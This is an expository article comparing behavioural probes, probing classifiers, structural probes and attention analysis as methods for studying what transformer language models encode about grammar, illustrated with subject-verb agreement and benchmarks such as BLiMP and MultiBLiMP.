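# Probing classifiers, structural probes, behavioural probes and attention analysis compared as ways of studying language models

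## What the four methods read from a transformer

A language model is a neural network trained to predict words from large amounts of text. It mostly produces grammatical sentences even though nobody programs grammar rules into it, and since the mid-2010s researchers have tried to find out what such models learn about language and where in the network that information is stored. Much of that work relies on four methods. A behavioural probe tests the model's output. A probing classifier is a small supervised model trained to predict a property of a word or sentence from the network's internal vectors. A structural probe tests whether the distances between those vectors reflect the shape of a syntax tree. Attention analysis studies the weights that set how much each word contributes to the processing of another.

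Early work tested models on grammar, often on subject–verb agreement. An English present-tense verb has to match its subject in number (singular or plural), however many words separate the two. In "The keys to the cabinet rust", the verb is plural because "keys" is plural, even though the noun right before the verb is singular. A noun like "cabinet", which stands between the subject and verb and has the opposite number to the subject, is called an attractor. Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) point out in *Under the Hood* that a model that gets agreement right must detect the subject's number, retain it across the words in between, and work out which noun goes with which verb.

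People also make agreement errors when an attractor, a noun that differs in number from the subject, comes between the subject and the verb. Bock and Miller showed in 1991 that speakers who hear the opening "the key to the cabinets" sometimes continue with "are", and *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* (2023) starts from this result. The construction is useful for testing whether a system follows grammar or word order, because a system that matched the verb to the nearest noun would write "are" instead of "is".

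### From words to probabilities

Nearly all current language models are transformers, an architecture that dates from 2017. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens. "The keys to the cabinet rust" could come out as six tokens, one per word, but a rare form like "rusts" may well be split into "rust" and "s". López-Otal, Gracia and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic Interpretability of Transformer-based Language Models*, explain that the tokenizer of BERT, a much-studied model from Google, splits off common pieces such as "-ing", while the GPT models use a scheme that comes from text compression and ignores linguistic boundaries.

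A look-up table then turns each token into a vector, its embedding. At this point "keys" has the same vector in every sentence. The vectors pass through a stack of layers with the same design, and each layer outputs an updated vector for every token, called a hidden state. The standard small version of BERT has twelve layers, and each hidden state is a list of 768 numbers.

A layer has two parts. The first is attention, which moves information between tokens through several heads working in parallel. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) briefly describes the mechanism. A head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value vector. (This "key" is unrelated to the word "keys" in the example.) To update "rust", the head multiplies the query of "rust" with the key of every token it may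 draw on, which gives one score per token. A normalising step turns the scores into attention weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. The head's output is the average of the value vectors, weighted by these attention weights. If a head gives 0.8 to "keys" and 0.05 to "cabinet" (invented numbers), most of what it contributes to "rust" comes from the value vector of "keys".

The second part of the layer, a feed-forward network, transforms each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the existing vector, so information that an early layer adds can persist into later ones.

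After the last layer, the model converts a hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The type of model determines which hidden state it uses. In a decoder, such as the GPT models, each token can draw only on the tokens to its left, and the model predicts the next token from the hidden state of the latest one. It therefore chooses between "rust" and "rusts" at "cabinet", so by the final layer the hidden state of this singular noun has to carry the information that a plural verb is due. An encoder, such as BERT, draws on the whole sentence at once. It learns by filling in blanks, so researchers test the verb by replacing "rust" with a blank and reading the probabilities at that position. A third type, the encoder–decoder, combines the two and is used mostly for tasks like translation.

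Researchers have traced grammatical number through both main types of transformer. In Gemma 2B, a small decoder from Google, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, replaced hidden states one at a time and checked the effect on the verb. Replacements at the subject noun in early layers flipped the verb's number. In higher layers, they found an attention head that writes the subject's number along a single direction of the vector space, and neurons in later feed-forward networks that respond to this signal and raise the scores of the matching verb forms. In BERT, Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, located number at the subject's position in the first layers and at the masked verb's position in the last. In the middle layers it can spread over several positions, particularly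 when another word in the sentence also indicates the number, so a method that reads one position at one layer can easily miss it.

### One question in four forms

Does the model know that the subject is plural? "Know" is too vague to measure, and each method replaces it with something more definite.

A behavioural probe reads the model's output probabilities. The tester gives a decoder "The keys to the cabinet" and compares the probability of "rust" with that of "rusts"; with an encoder, the tester compares the two at the masked position. The model passes if "rust" gets the higher probability. Tokenization can invalidate the test. If the tokenizer splits "rusts" into "rust" and "s", the token "rust" begins both verbs, so its probability can never be lower than that of "rusts". A single pass also proves little. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language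 Models* (2026), a preprint survey, notes that a preference for "The keys are" over "The keys is" might come from local word frequency or from memory. An attractor, such as the singular "cabinet" between "keys" and the verb, makes the word-frequency explanation harder to sustain because the nearest noun favours the wrong verb form.

A probing classifier takes its reading from the hidden states. The researcher runs many sentences with singular and plural subjects through the model, leaves the model's own weights untouched, collects the hidden states at a chosen layer and position, and trains the classifier to label each one "singular subject" or "plural subject". High accuracy on new sentences indicates that the states contain the information. The position matters a good deal here. At "keys" the task is close to trivial, because the word itself is plural. At "cabinet" it is more interesting: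 a classifier that recovers "plural" there must be picking up something that came from elsewhere in the sentence. (In an encoder that something may be the verb, unless the researcher blanks it out.)

The structural probe also works on hidden states, but it compares the states of different words. In a dependency tree, a common way to draw syntax, each word is attached to the word it depends on. "Keys" is attached directly to "rust", one step away, while "cabinet" is two steps away in the widely used Universal Dependencies scheme, because the path runs through "keys". In the sentence itself, however, "cabinet" is next to the verb and "keys" is four words back. A structural probe learns a linear map under which distances between hidden states approximate distances in the tree. The test for this sentence is whether "keys" then lies closer to "rust" than "cabinet" does. The probe does not measure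 number, so a good result indicates that the states encode which noun the verb belongs to, but does not show whether they mark that noun as plural.

Attention analysis reads the attention weights inside the layers. The analyst looks for a head that, at "rust", puts its largest weight on "keys". Earlier work found four such heads in the small version of GPT-2, according to Timkey and Linzen (2026) in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*. To qualify, a head's largest weight at verbs had to fall on the subject at least 10% more often than one would expect from the subject's most frequent position. This, again, is evidence of a link between two words, not of whether the subject is plural. In a decoder, the verb is already part of the input when a head attends from "rust" to "keys". That attention can help to predict what follows the verb, but only attention from "cabinet" or an earlier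 token can help to choose "rust" over "rusts".

So even for a single sentence, researchers use the four methods to answer slightly different questions. A comparison also has to cover architecture, access and what each method reveals about layers and processing. Any model that outputs probabilities or text allows some behavioural test, whereas attention analysis needs a model with attention weights. Behavioural probes often need only inputs and outputs, while the other three methods need the model's internals. Behavioural probes alone reveal little about layers and processing, but researchers can repeat the other three methods at every layer.

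### Present, used, and visible in behaviour

The four methods are used to make three different claims. One is that information is present in a hidden state, meaning that a classifier can extract it. Another is that the model uses that information, meaning that changing it changes the output. The third is that the model's behaviour is correct. A fair share of the disputes about these methods comes from inferring one claim from another.

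Lasri and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, observe that most studies of grammatical number only train a classifier, which does not show whether the model uses the encoding that the classifier found. They call an encoding "functional" only if the model uses it. Establishing that requires an intervention, a deliberate change to the model's internal state. Hao and Linzen trained linear classifiers on BERT to find the directions in which singular and plural subjects differ, then moved hidden states from the singular side to the plural side, or the reverse. Before the intervention, BERT chose correctly between "is" and "are" in 91.7% of cases. After an intervention on all positions at layer 8, it chose wrongly in 84.6%. BERT therefore used the encoded number information, at least for the one sentence pattern in the test data.

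Solinsky and Pakhomov studied Pythia-70M, a very small open decoder, using a sparse autoencoder. This is an auxiliary network that rewrites each hidden state as a short list of features. When they removed the "plural" features from a plural subject, the model produced singular verbs. But only some of the features found on plural nouns affected the verb, and a classifier could have reached a high score using any of them, including those with no effect. The corresponding "singular" features had less effect, which suggests that the model marks the plural and treats the singular as a default. A classifier with two labels, singular and plural, has no obvious way to show this.

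Evidence of use is weaker still for attention. Timkey and Linzen forced the four GPT-2 heads to attend only to the wrong noun in sentences such as "The flower by the bed is", then checked whether the model preferred "made" (which suits a bed) over "blooming". They scored the model 1 if it continued as if the flower were the only noun and 0 as if the bed were. The average fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so the heads have some influence, but the model still favoured the true subject. Only one of two measures showed a larger effect than the same treatment of randomly chosen heads. The test covered just 48 sentences and one small model, but it is enough to rule out inferring that a head is how the model finds the subject merely because it links verb and subject.

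### Two meanings of "probing", and the size of the field

The terminology can confuse newcomers because papers use it inconsistently. López-Otal and colleagues warn that some papers use "probing" for any attempt to discover what a model has learned, while others, including their own, reserve it for studies that train an external classifier on the model's internal representations. Behavioural probes count as probing only in the wider sense. "Structural probe" usually refers to the tree-distance method that Hewitt and Manning introduced in 2019, but Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, use "structural probing" for ordinary classifiers, including one that labels parts of speech.

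*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) is a systematic review of work on syntax in transformers up to July 2025. It covers 337 articles and 3,074 individual results, and excludes recurrent networks and encoder–decoders. The review sorts studies into three classes. Behavioural studies evaluate the model's output. Probing studies, which include work with the structural probe, look for information in internal representations, usually with a trained classifier. The 140 mechanistic studies investigate the model's internal workings, a definition that covers attention analysis. A study of internal workings counts as mechanistic even if it also trains a probe.

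Graichen and colleagues' review found that probing studies of encoders fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023. They suggest that the reason may be growing awareness of the method's limits after an influential critique by Yonatan Belinkov in 2022. That is probably not the whole reason, because research on syntax as a whole peaked in 2022, researchers were turning to decoders, and the review classifies some studies that use probes as mechanistic. In total, 147 studies in the database use probing in some form. Of these, 85% report that they recovered syntactic information, at about the same rate for every kind of syntax. But behavioural scores differ clearly from one phenomenon to the next, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a successful probe measures how well a model handles a construction.

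In the Graichen review, 69% of the articles study only English. BERT alone accounts for 30% of the results, and BERT with its variants for 58%. Of the studies, 59% look only at encoders, 28% only at decoders, and 13% at both, although the large chatbots now in use are decoders. López-Otal and colleagues found the same preference for BERT in their review of 160 studies of model internals. They attribute it to BERT being small and open, while later models are closed or take more resources to analyse. Only 19% of the articles in the Graichen review use interventions, so the field has far more evidence about what information models contain and how they behave than about which information they use.

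## How behavioural probes test a model through its outputs

Behavioural probes come in two main forms. One compares the probabilities that a model assigns to two sentences. The other prompts the model with a question about the sentences and examines its answer. Both use only the model's output, but they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model, and researchers have done a good deal of work since 2023 to find out why.

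### Scoring a minimal pair

A sentence's probability is a poor measure of how grammatical it is, because length and rare words also lower the probability. A short ungrammatical sentence often scores higher than a long grammatical one. Testers therefore compare minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in a single feature. "The keys to the cabinet rust" and "The keys to the cabinet rusts" differ only in the verb's ending, so most of the other influences on their probability cancel out.

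For a decoder, the log-probability of a sentence is the sum over its tokens (the upright bar means "given"):

log P(sentence) = log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Suppose that after "The keys to the cabinet" a model gives "rust" a probability of 0.004 and "rusts" 0.001, and that it gives a full stop 0.2 after either verb. With these invented numbers and natural logarithms, the scores are:

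| Part of the sentence | "… rust." | "… rusts." |
|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | −21.00 | −21.00 |
| Verb | −5.52 | −6.91 |
| Full stop | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| Sum | −28.13 | −29.52 |

The grammatical sentence wins by 1.39, which means that it is four times as probable. The tester repeats this for every pair in a set and reports the share that came out right:

accuracy = (pairs in which the acceptable sentence has the higher probability) ÷ (all pairs)

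Random guessing scores 50%. Accuracy ignores how large the difference in probability between the two sentences is, so *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) also reports the average difference in log-probability as a measure of the model's certainty.

An encoder does not predict from left to right, so it has no such sum to offer. Salazar and colleagues proposed a substitute in 2020, the pseudo-log-likelihood (PLL). The tester blanks out each word in turn, reads the log-probability of the true word given all the others, and adds up the results:

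PLL(sentence) = log P(w₁ | all other words) + … + log P(wₙ | all other words)

In the example, the wrong verb can lower the sum twice. "Rusts" is improbable with a plural subject, and when the tester blanks out "keys", the singular verb makes "key" more probable and "keys" less probable. The sum is not a true probability, because each word is used to predict the others, but testers compare the sums for the two sentences in a pair in the same way. Hu and Levy (2023) used a version of this sum for Flan-T5, a family of encoder–decoders, in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*.

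The scoring method can change the result. Some studies compare only the two verbs after the shared beginning, whereas whole-sentence scoring also counts what comes after the verb. If the model above gave the full stop a probability of 0.9 after "rusts" instead of 0.2, the ungrammatical sentence would score higher (0.001 × 0.9 is more than 0.004 × 0.2), even though the model still preferred "rust" at the verb. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) compared the methods on the same data in *BLiMP* and found broadly similar results overall, but one of their models, Transformer-XL, did much worse on subject–verb agreement when the rest of the sentence counted. Whole-sentence scoring does avoid the problem of split verbs, because the comparison then depends on whether the model continues "rust" with a full stop or with "s".

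Dividing the score by the number of tokens, as *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) does, can bring the problem back. Suppose the tokenizer splits "rusts" and the totals in the table stay the same. The first sentence then has seven tokens and averages −4.02, while the second has eight and averages −3.69, so the ungrammatical sentence scores higher. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) cites a real case, from work by Ide and colleagues, in which normalisation materially changed the judgements.

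Fill-in-the-blank tests of facts also measure the probability a model assigns to a word. The tester gives the model "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large", an item from Hu and Levy's first experiment, and looks up the probability of "wings". A low probability is harder to interpret here because there is no wrong answer to compare it with. The model may lack the fact, or it may assign a higher probability to a different wording, such as "colourful wings".

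### From agreement to BLiMP

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg introduced the minimal-pair test for neural language models in 2016. They took sentences from Wikipedia, switched the verb between singular and plural, and compared the probabilities a model gave the two forms after the same opening words. The models of the time struggled when the verb was far from its subject or when an attractor, a noun that differs in number from the subject, came between them. In 2018 Marvin and Linzen controlled the difficulty by generating sentences from a grammar, using a vocabulary of fewer than 200 words. They also tested reflexive pronouns ("themselves") and negative polarity items, words such as "ever" that normally need a negation or something like it. They preferred to compare the probabilities of whole sentences.

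BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, applied this method to a broad range of English grammar. Linguists wrote templates, and a program filled them from a vocabulary of over 3,000 entries to produce 67 sets of 1,000 pairs. Each set covers one contrast, such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" against "Rachelle had bought that chairs". Warstadt and colleagues sort the sets into 12 phenomena. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) gives 13, as do Hu and Levy, who list semantic selection (which kinds of noun a verb accepts) as a separate category.

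To check the labels, Warstadt and colleagues had crowd workers choose the better sentence in a sample of pairs. The majority vote matched the label in 96.4% of cases, and individual workers matched it in 88.6%. GPT-2, the best of the four models in the first tests, scored 81.5%. It came within two points of individual humans on subject–verb agreement (89.0% against 90.9%) but trailed them by 14 points on island effects, the limits on which part of a sentence a speaker can form a question about. On agreement, GPT-2 did 22 points worse when a singular noun came between a plural subject and its verb, as in "The sisters of Cheryl bake" and the cabinet sentence, than when there was no such attractor.

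*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises BLiMP's template-generated sentences for low structural diversity and implausible meanings. Warstadt and colleagues had already conceded that the program sometimes produces odd sentences like "Sam ran around some glaciers". They argue that both sentences in a pair are then equally odd, so grammar still explains the difference between them. This answers the criticism about meaning, but a model can still do well on a set by handling one sentence pattern well.

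### Results in English and in other languages

Later models have caught up with people on much of BLiMP. Graichen and colleagues collected English scores from 25 papers, 11 of which gave results by category. All but eight of the 368 category scores were above the baseline, and the best model equalled or beat humans in 7 of the 11 categories in the review. The human standard is lower than it sounds, though, because the BLiMP paper's scores by phenomenon come from individual crowd workers, who agreed with the labels clearly less often than the majority vote did.

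The median score across models is above 85% for every kind of agreement, but below 75% for binding (which noun a word like "himself" can refer to), argument structure, negative polarity items, control and raising, quantifiers and islands. Graichen and colleagues read this as a divide between formal syntax, which models handle well, and the interface between syntax and semantics, where a sentence's acceptability also depends on its meaning. Ellipsis is an exception, since several models match humans on it, but BLiMP tests only a few special cases. The medians include both large and very small models, so they are a better guide to which phenomena are hard than to how well a current model does. A model that ranks high on one phenomenon also tends to rank high on the others.

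The divide is less clear outside the benchmarks. Graichen and colleagues examined 1,557 scores from 76 studies and 113 languages, and again found that scores were above average for agreement and below average for argument structure and negation. But scores for hierarchical structure, a clear case of formal syntax, were also below average.

Most of the agreement scores in that collection come from MultiBLiMP, which covers 101 languages with 128,321 pairs. Writing templates by hand for so many languages would be impractical, so Jumelet and colleagues automated the work. Their program takes sentences from treebanks (collections of text with syntactic annotation), finds the subject and verb, and replaces the verb with a form that should not agree with the subject. Before making these swaps, it uses corpus counts to exclude languages where the changed sentence would still be grammatical. In Turkish,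 for example, a plural subject can take a singular verb, and usually does, so a model could be marked wrong for a correct preference.

Among the 42 models tested, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B tied for the highest average accuracy, at 90.2%. Both reached about 99% in English, but on the less common languages (the bottom 60% by frequency in web text) they scored 81.1% and 78.3%, respectively. On 14 languages, the most accurate model was a Goldfish model, one of a series of small models each trained on a single language. Post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a chat assistant, lowered accuracy by about three points. Models were less certain when an attractor differed in number from the subject, but the distance between subject and verb did not reduce their certainty. Models also made more errors when the tokenizer split the correct verb form into more pieces than the incorrect one,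 an effect unrelated to grammar.

Agreement in well-resourced languages is thus close to solved, and *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) describes MultiBLiMP as "fairly simple". Polarity items, which *BLiMPPI* (2026) tests in many languages, are harder for models. In Slovak, for example, six models averaged 80.7% on BLiMPPI's pairs, compared with 90.3% on MultiBLiMP's.

### Asking the model instead

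A metalinguistic prompt is a question about a piece of language, such as "Which of these two sentences is better?" Anyone can type one into a chatbot without needing log-probabilities, which many commercial services withhold. However, it requires more of the model than a probability reading does, because the model has to interpret the question, apply whatever it has learned about grammar to the quoted sentences, and give its answer in the right format.

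Hu and Levy set out to measure the difference. For the cabinet sentence, the direct method compares "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". The prompt quotes those words as the start of a sentence and asks which word will probably follow, and the tester again compares "is" and "are". If the model did this task perfectly, the probabilities would be identical. They tested six models, three sizes of Flan-T5 (80 million to 3 billion parameters) and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, in four experiments:

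| Experiment | Task | Material |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predict the last word | 384 simple factual sentences and 222 news items |
| 2 | Choose the more plausible last word | 395 pairs, such as "The archer released the arrow/interview" |
| 3a | Judge one sentence at a time | 735 pairs from BLiMP and SyntaxGym, a similar test collection |
| 3b | Choose the better of two sentences | The same 735 pairs |

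Each experiment used the direct measure and three kinds of prompt: a simple question, an instruction that opens with "You are a helpful writing assistant", and a more complex question that puts extra text between the sentence and the answer. The direct measure nearly always did best. The exceptions were in the first two experiments. For instance, the smallest Flan-T5 predicted words best with the instruction. Experiment 3a favoured the direct measure, because that measure always compared the two sentences of a pair while the prompts required a separate yes or no for each. When Experiment 3b put both sentences in the prompt, every model that had been above chance improved, but the direct measure stayed ahead.

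Hu and Levy also checked, item by item, whether a model's prompted preferences matched its probabilities. The correlation was high for some combinations, but it generally weakened as the task moved from predicting a word to comparing sentences and the prompt from the simple question to the complex one. They concluded that a model's failure on a metalinguistic prompt is not conclusive evidence that it lacks the grammar being tested. They were responding to an ongoing debate in which Katzir and Dentella and colleagues had drawn negative conclusions about ChatGPT and GPT-3 from prompts.

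Hu and Levy found the opposite in a Mandarin follow-up. When GPT-3.5 had to choose between two Chinese sentences, the direct measure was about 60% accurate and the prompts about 80%. Hu and Levy suggest that a model tuned for English may be bad at scoring Chinese sentences without context, and that the Chinese text of the prompt provided some.

### Does the gap close in larger models?

Developmental psychologists face a similar problem when they test children, who may fail because the question is confusing or there is too much to remember, rather than because they lack the ability being tested. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, applied this idea of task demands to 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. If task demands cause the gap between direct and prompted scores, the gap should be widest in the weakest models. They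 found this pattern for word prediction, both across model sizes and during the training of a single 7-billion-parameter model. The evidence is weaker for grammaticality, where the effect of size was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). In two of the five model families, the gap hardly changed because the prompted answers stayed near chance at every size.

Hu and Levy found direct measurement more accurate than prompting, but the ranking reversed in the larger open models available by 2025. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested 21 models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,048 minimal pairs, using eight prompts. Direct measurement was more accurate for models below 70 billion parameters, and prompting was more accurate for models of 70 billion or more.

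Their other finding, that the two methods measure different things, has held up better. In the same study, most models were accurate under both methods, yet Cohen's kappa between the two methods' answers was only about 0.25 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Song and colleagues also tested whether prompted answers are a kind of introspection. If they were, a model's answers should match its own probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a nearly identical model, such as the same model trained from a different random start. They found no such advantage, so although the answers carry information about grammar, there is no sign that they draw on the model's own probabilities.

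Style is another complication with newer models. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, studied emphasis. If Mary gave her teacher one book and gave her friend another, "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is true and "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false. He tested 17 models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families on 282 such pairs, with emphasis marked in eight ways, including capitals and bold type. Sentence probabilities beat chance in every model and beat prompting in the small ones, as in earlier work. But in Gemma 4 models with 12 billion or more parameters, prompting the model to choose between the two sentences worked much better than comparing their probabilities.

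Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely write capitals or bold type spontaneously, so the emphasis is improbable and adds noise to the comparison. In a prompt, the emphasis is part of the input, so the model doesn't have to produce it. To test this, he replaced the usual markers with random symbols, as in "$:#book#:$", which no model would be likely to write. Accuracy fell under both methods, but it fell proportionally more with sentence probabilities than with the forced choice, as his explanation predicts.

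The evidence is even less settled for meaning in context. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested scalar inferences, such as the step from "some" to "not all". Prompting and direct probability measurement again gave different results, but neither was consistently better, and no type of prompt was reliably closer to the direct measure. Some questions require prompting. *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* (2025) points out that when "he" could refer to either John or Bill, only a prompt can separate the two readings, because they share the same string and therefore the same probability.

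Prompting introduces position bias, a tendency for models to favour an option because of its place in the list. If a model always picks the first sentence, its answers don't measure its grammatical competence. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* therefore presents each pair in both orders and reports how often the answer stays the same. Hu and Levy, Hu and Frank, Song and colleagues, and Pasternak also used both orders. These four studies read the answer directly from the model's next-token probabilities, without letting it reason first, so their prompted scores may well understate what a current reasoning model can do.

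### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish competence, what speakers know of their language, from performance, what they do with that knowledge under limits of memory and attention. Hu and Levy suggest a similar distinction for models, treating string probabilities as competence and answers to prompts as performance. Katzir rejects the distinction for language models. A person who gets a long sentence wrong can correct the mistake with more time, but extra time doesn't change a model's next-word probabilities, so in his view its mistakes are failures of competence. Hu and Levy reply that models do correct errors when the prompt contains examples or lets them write out their reasoning.

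The results from larger models fit poorly with Hu and Levy's proposal, which treats probabilities as competence and prompted answers as performance. From about 70 billion parameters, prompted answers were more accurate than probabilities, and it is hard to see how performance could exceed competence. Pasternak offers a looser analogy, in which probabilities correspond to producing language and prompts to understanding it, and neither is the true measure. This better fits the low agreement between the methods. It also means that the claim that a model knows grammatical agreement is incomplete unless the tester says which measure it is based on.

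### From scores to knowledge

A model can score well on a behavioural probe by relying on surface cues. The first BLiMP tests by Warstadt and colleagues included a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the previous four using counts from a large corpus. Although it has essentially no grammar, it scored 61.2% overall and 79.5% on irregular verb forms. GPT-2 scored 81.5% overall, so it must use more than local word counts, but the score doesn't identify what else it uses.

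Warstadt and colleagues give an example in which models seemed to have learned a grammatical rule but probably hadn't. An English clause leaves something out after "what" ("Brett knew what many waiters find") but not after "that". The models mostly rejected sentences in which "what" came with nothing left out, but they failed to reject "Brett knew that many waiters find", where the object is missing. If they had learned how "what" and the missing object belong together, they should have passed both tests. Either set of sentence pairs alone would have led to the wrong conclusion.

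Testers can guard against this by using rare or invented words, which a model can't have memorised in the right combination. Graichen and colleagues note that performance on agreement often drops for such words, so at least part of the usual score depends on familiar vocabulary. Testers can also remove the information that the task depends on. When Pasternak deleted the context that made one emphasis right and the other wrong, the larger models still scored slightly above chance, which means that some items gave the answer away. Neither precaution shows that a model would follow grammar when it conflicts with frequency. According to *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026), Katzir found prompts on which a model that would probably pass the usual benchmarks preferred a likely but ungrammatical continuation.

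A bad score is just as ambiguous. A model tested with prompts may fail because of the question itself, especially if the model is small. A model tested through its probabilities may fail because of a split verb, an unusual style or a lack of context, as perhaps happened in the Mandarin test. A failure is better evidence that the model lacks the ability being tested when both methods produce it.

Even a correct and well-controlled result does not by itself show which mechanism the model used. A model that matches the verb to the first noun in the sentence would choose "rust" after "The keys to the cabinet", and so would a model that identifies the subject. The tester can distinguish them with "In the cabinet the keys rust", where the first noun is not the subject. This works only because the two mechanisms lead to different verbs. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that Pythia-70M seems to mark plural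 subjects and treat the singular as a default. But a model that marked both numbers could make exactly the same choices, and no minimal pair would then distinguish the two.

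## How probing classifiers decode properties from hidden states

Researchers can look beyond a model's outputs by training a probing classifier, or probe, on its hidden states. Because the probe also learns, part of its success may come from its own training rather than from anything the original model learned.

### The formal framework

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, defines the method in terms of two models and two datasets. The original model f maps an input x to an output, and its developers trained it on a dataset D_O. Its hidden state for x at layer l is f_l(x). The probe g maps this hidden state to a predicted label ẑ:

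g: f_l(x) ↦ ẑ

The researcher trains g on a second dataset, D_P, in which every input comes with its true label z. The weights of f stay frozen, so training changes only the probe. The result is a performance score, usually accuracy on held-out examples:

PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P)

The score depends on all four terms in the brackets. If GPT-2 scores higher than BERT, the reason may be its architecture, its training text, or a probe that happens to suit how its hidden states are arranged.

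Belinkov also points out that researchers have to choose the property in advance and can only choose properties with annotated datasets, which are often in English. Early studies variously described a high score as a sign that the information was of good quality, readable or extractable, often without defining these terms. Much of the later debate is about which of these claims a score can support.

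### A probe for subject number

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether GPT-2 small, a 12-layer decoder, still encodes the subject's grammatical number when it predicts the verb. She writes 4,000 sentence openings like "The keys to the cabinet" and labels each one singular or plural according to its first noun. Half the subjects are plural. Within each half, the second noun is plural half the time, so that the probe can't score well by using the second noun instead of the subject.

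She runs every opening through GPT-2 and saves the hidden state of the last token at, say, layer 6. This gives her 4,000 vectors of 768 numbers each. The simplest probe is linear:

P(plural | h) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of 768 weights, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible. Geometrically, this fits a flat boundary to separate plural subjects from singular ones.

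The test sentences should contain subject nouns that do not appear in the training data in either singular or plural form. If "keys" appears in training, the probe may simply memorise that traces of this word go with the label "plural". To classify "The violins in the attic" correctly without training on "violin" or "violins", it has to use something that plural subjects have in common.

Suppose the probe labels 94% of the test sentences correctly (an invented figure). That number means little until she compares it with others, and Belinkov lists several baselines and upper bounds that researchers use:

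| Comparison | What it measures | Likely result in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess the most frequent label | Accuracy without any input | 50% |
| Train the probe on the plain embedding of the last word | What "cabinet" gives away without its context | About 50%, if the data are balanced |
| Train the probe on GPT-2 with random weights | What the architecture passes along without any training | Above 50% |
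| Train a separate model directly on the sentences | How well anything can do on these data | Close to 100% |

The third comparison uses a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Even there, attention mixes some of the vector for "keys" into the vector for "cabinet", and several studies have found that probes recover a good deal of information from untrained models. Only the probe's margin over that baseline reflects what GPT-2 learned from text.

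A proper probing experiment needs many probes. Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues (2021), in *Does My Representation Capture X?*, describe software that automates the process, and they calculate the total by multiplying the numbers of representations, tasks, probe types and settings. Twelve layers, one task, two probe types and 50 settings require 1,200 probes, excluding controls. Repeating the training matters because it is partly random. When Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *DIRECTPROBE*, trained the same classifier several times to predict the meanings of prepositions, its accuracy varied by up to about 8% between runs.

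### When the probe learns the task itself

A linear probe can separate hidden states only with flat boundaries. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network with one or more hidden layers, can find curved boundaries and combine features, which helps if the model stores the property in a complicated way. But if the hidden state at "cabinet" only preserves which words came before, a large enough probe could learn to infer from those words that the subject is plural, and its high score would reflect grammar that the probe itself had learned.

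Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this risk. A control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps that label the same in all sentences. In part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags, for instance, "cabinet" might count as an adverb wherever it occurs. No linguistic regularity connects the words with these labels, so a probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They then define:

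selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested the idea on ELMo, a language model from 2018 that uses a recurrent network instead of a transformer, with about 40,000 English training sentences from the Penn Treebank. One task was to tag parts of speech. The other was to find each word's head, the word it depends on in the syntax tree. (The bilinear probe is the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words.)

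| Probe | Task | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Part of speech | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | Part of speech | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | Part of speech | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Bilinear | Head | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | Head | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

On real part-of-speech tags, the linear probe and the large MLP are almost equally accurate, but the MLP also learns almost 93% of the meaningless labels, so its 0.1-point advantage is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. Shrinking the MLP from 1,000 hidden units to 10 barely reduced its accuracy and made it much more selective. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably help. The results for syntactic heads are harder to interpret. The MLP found more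 heads than the bilinear probe, so some information about syntax may be available only to a more flexible probe, and a researcher who uses only simple probes would miss it.

Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. A linear probe tagged parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first contextual layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe can identify the word itself more easily from the first layer, which helps with tagging because many words nearly always have the same tag.

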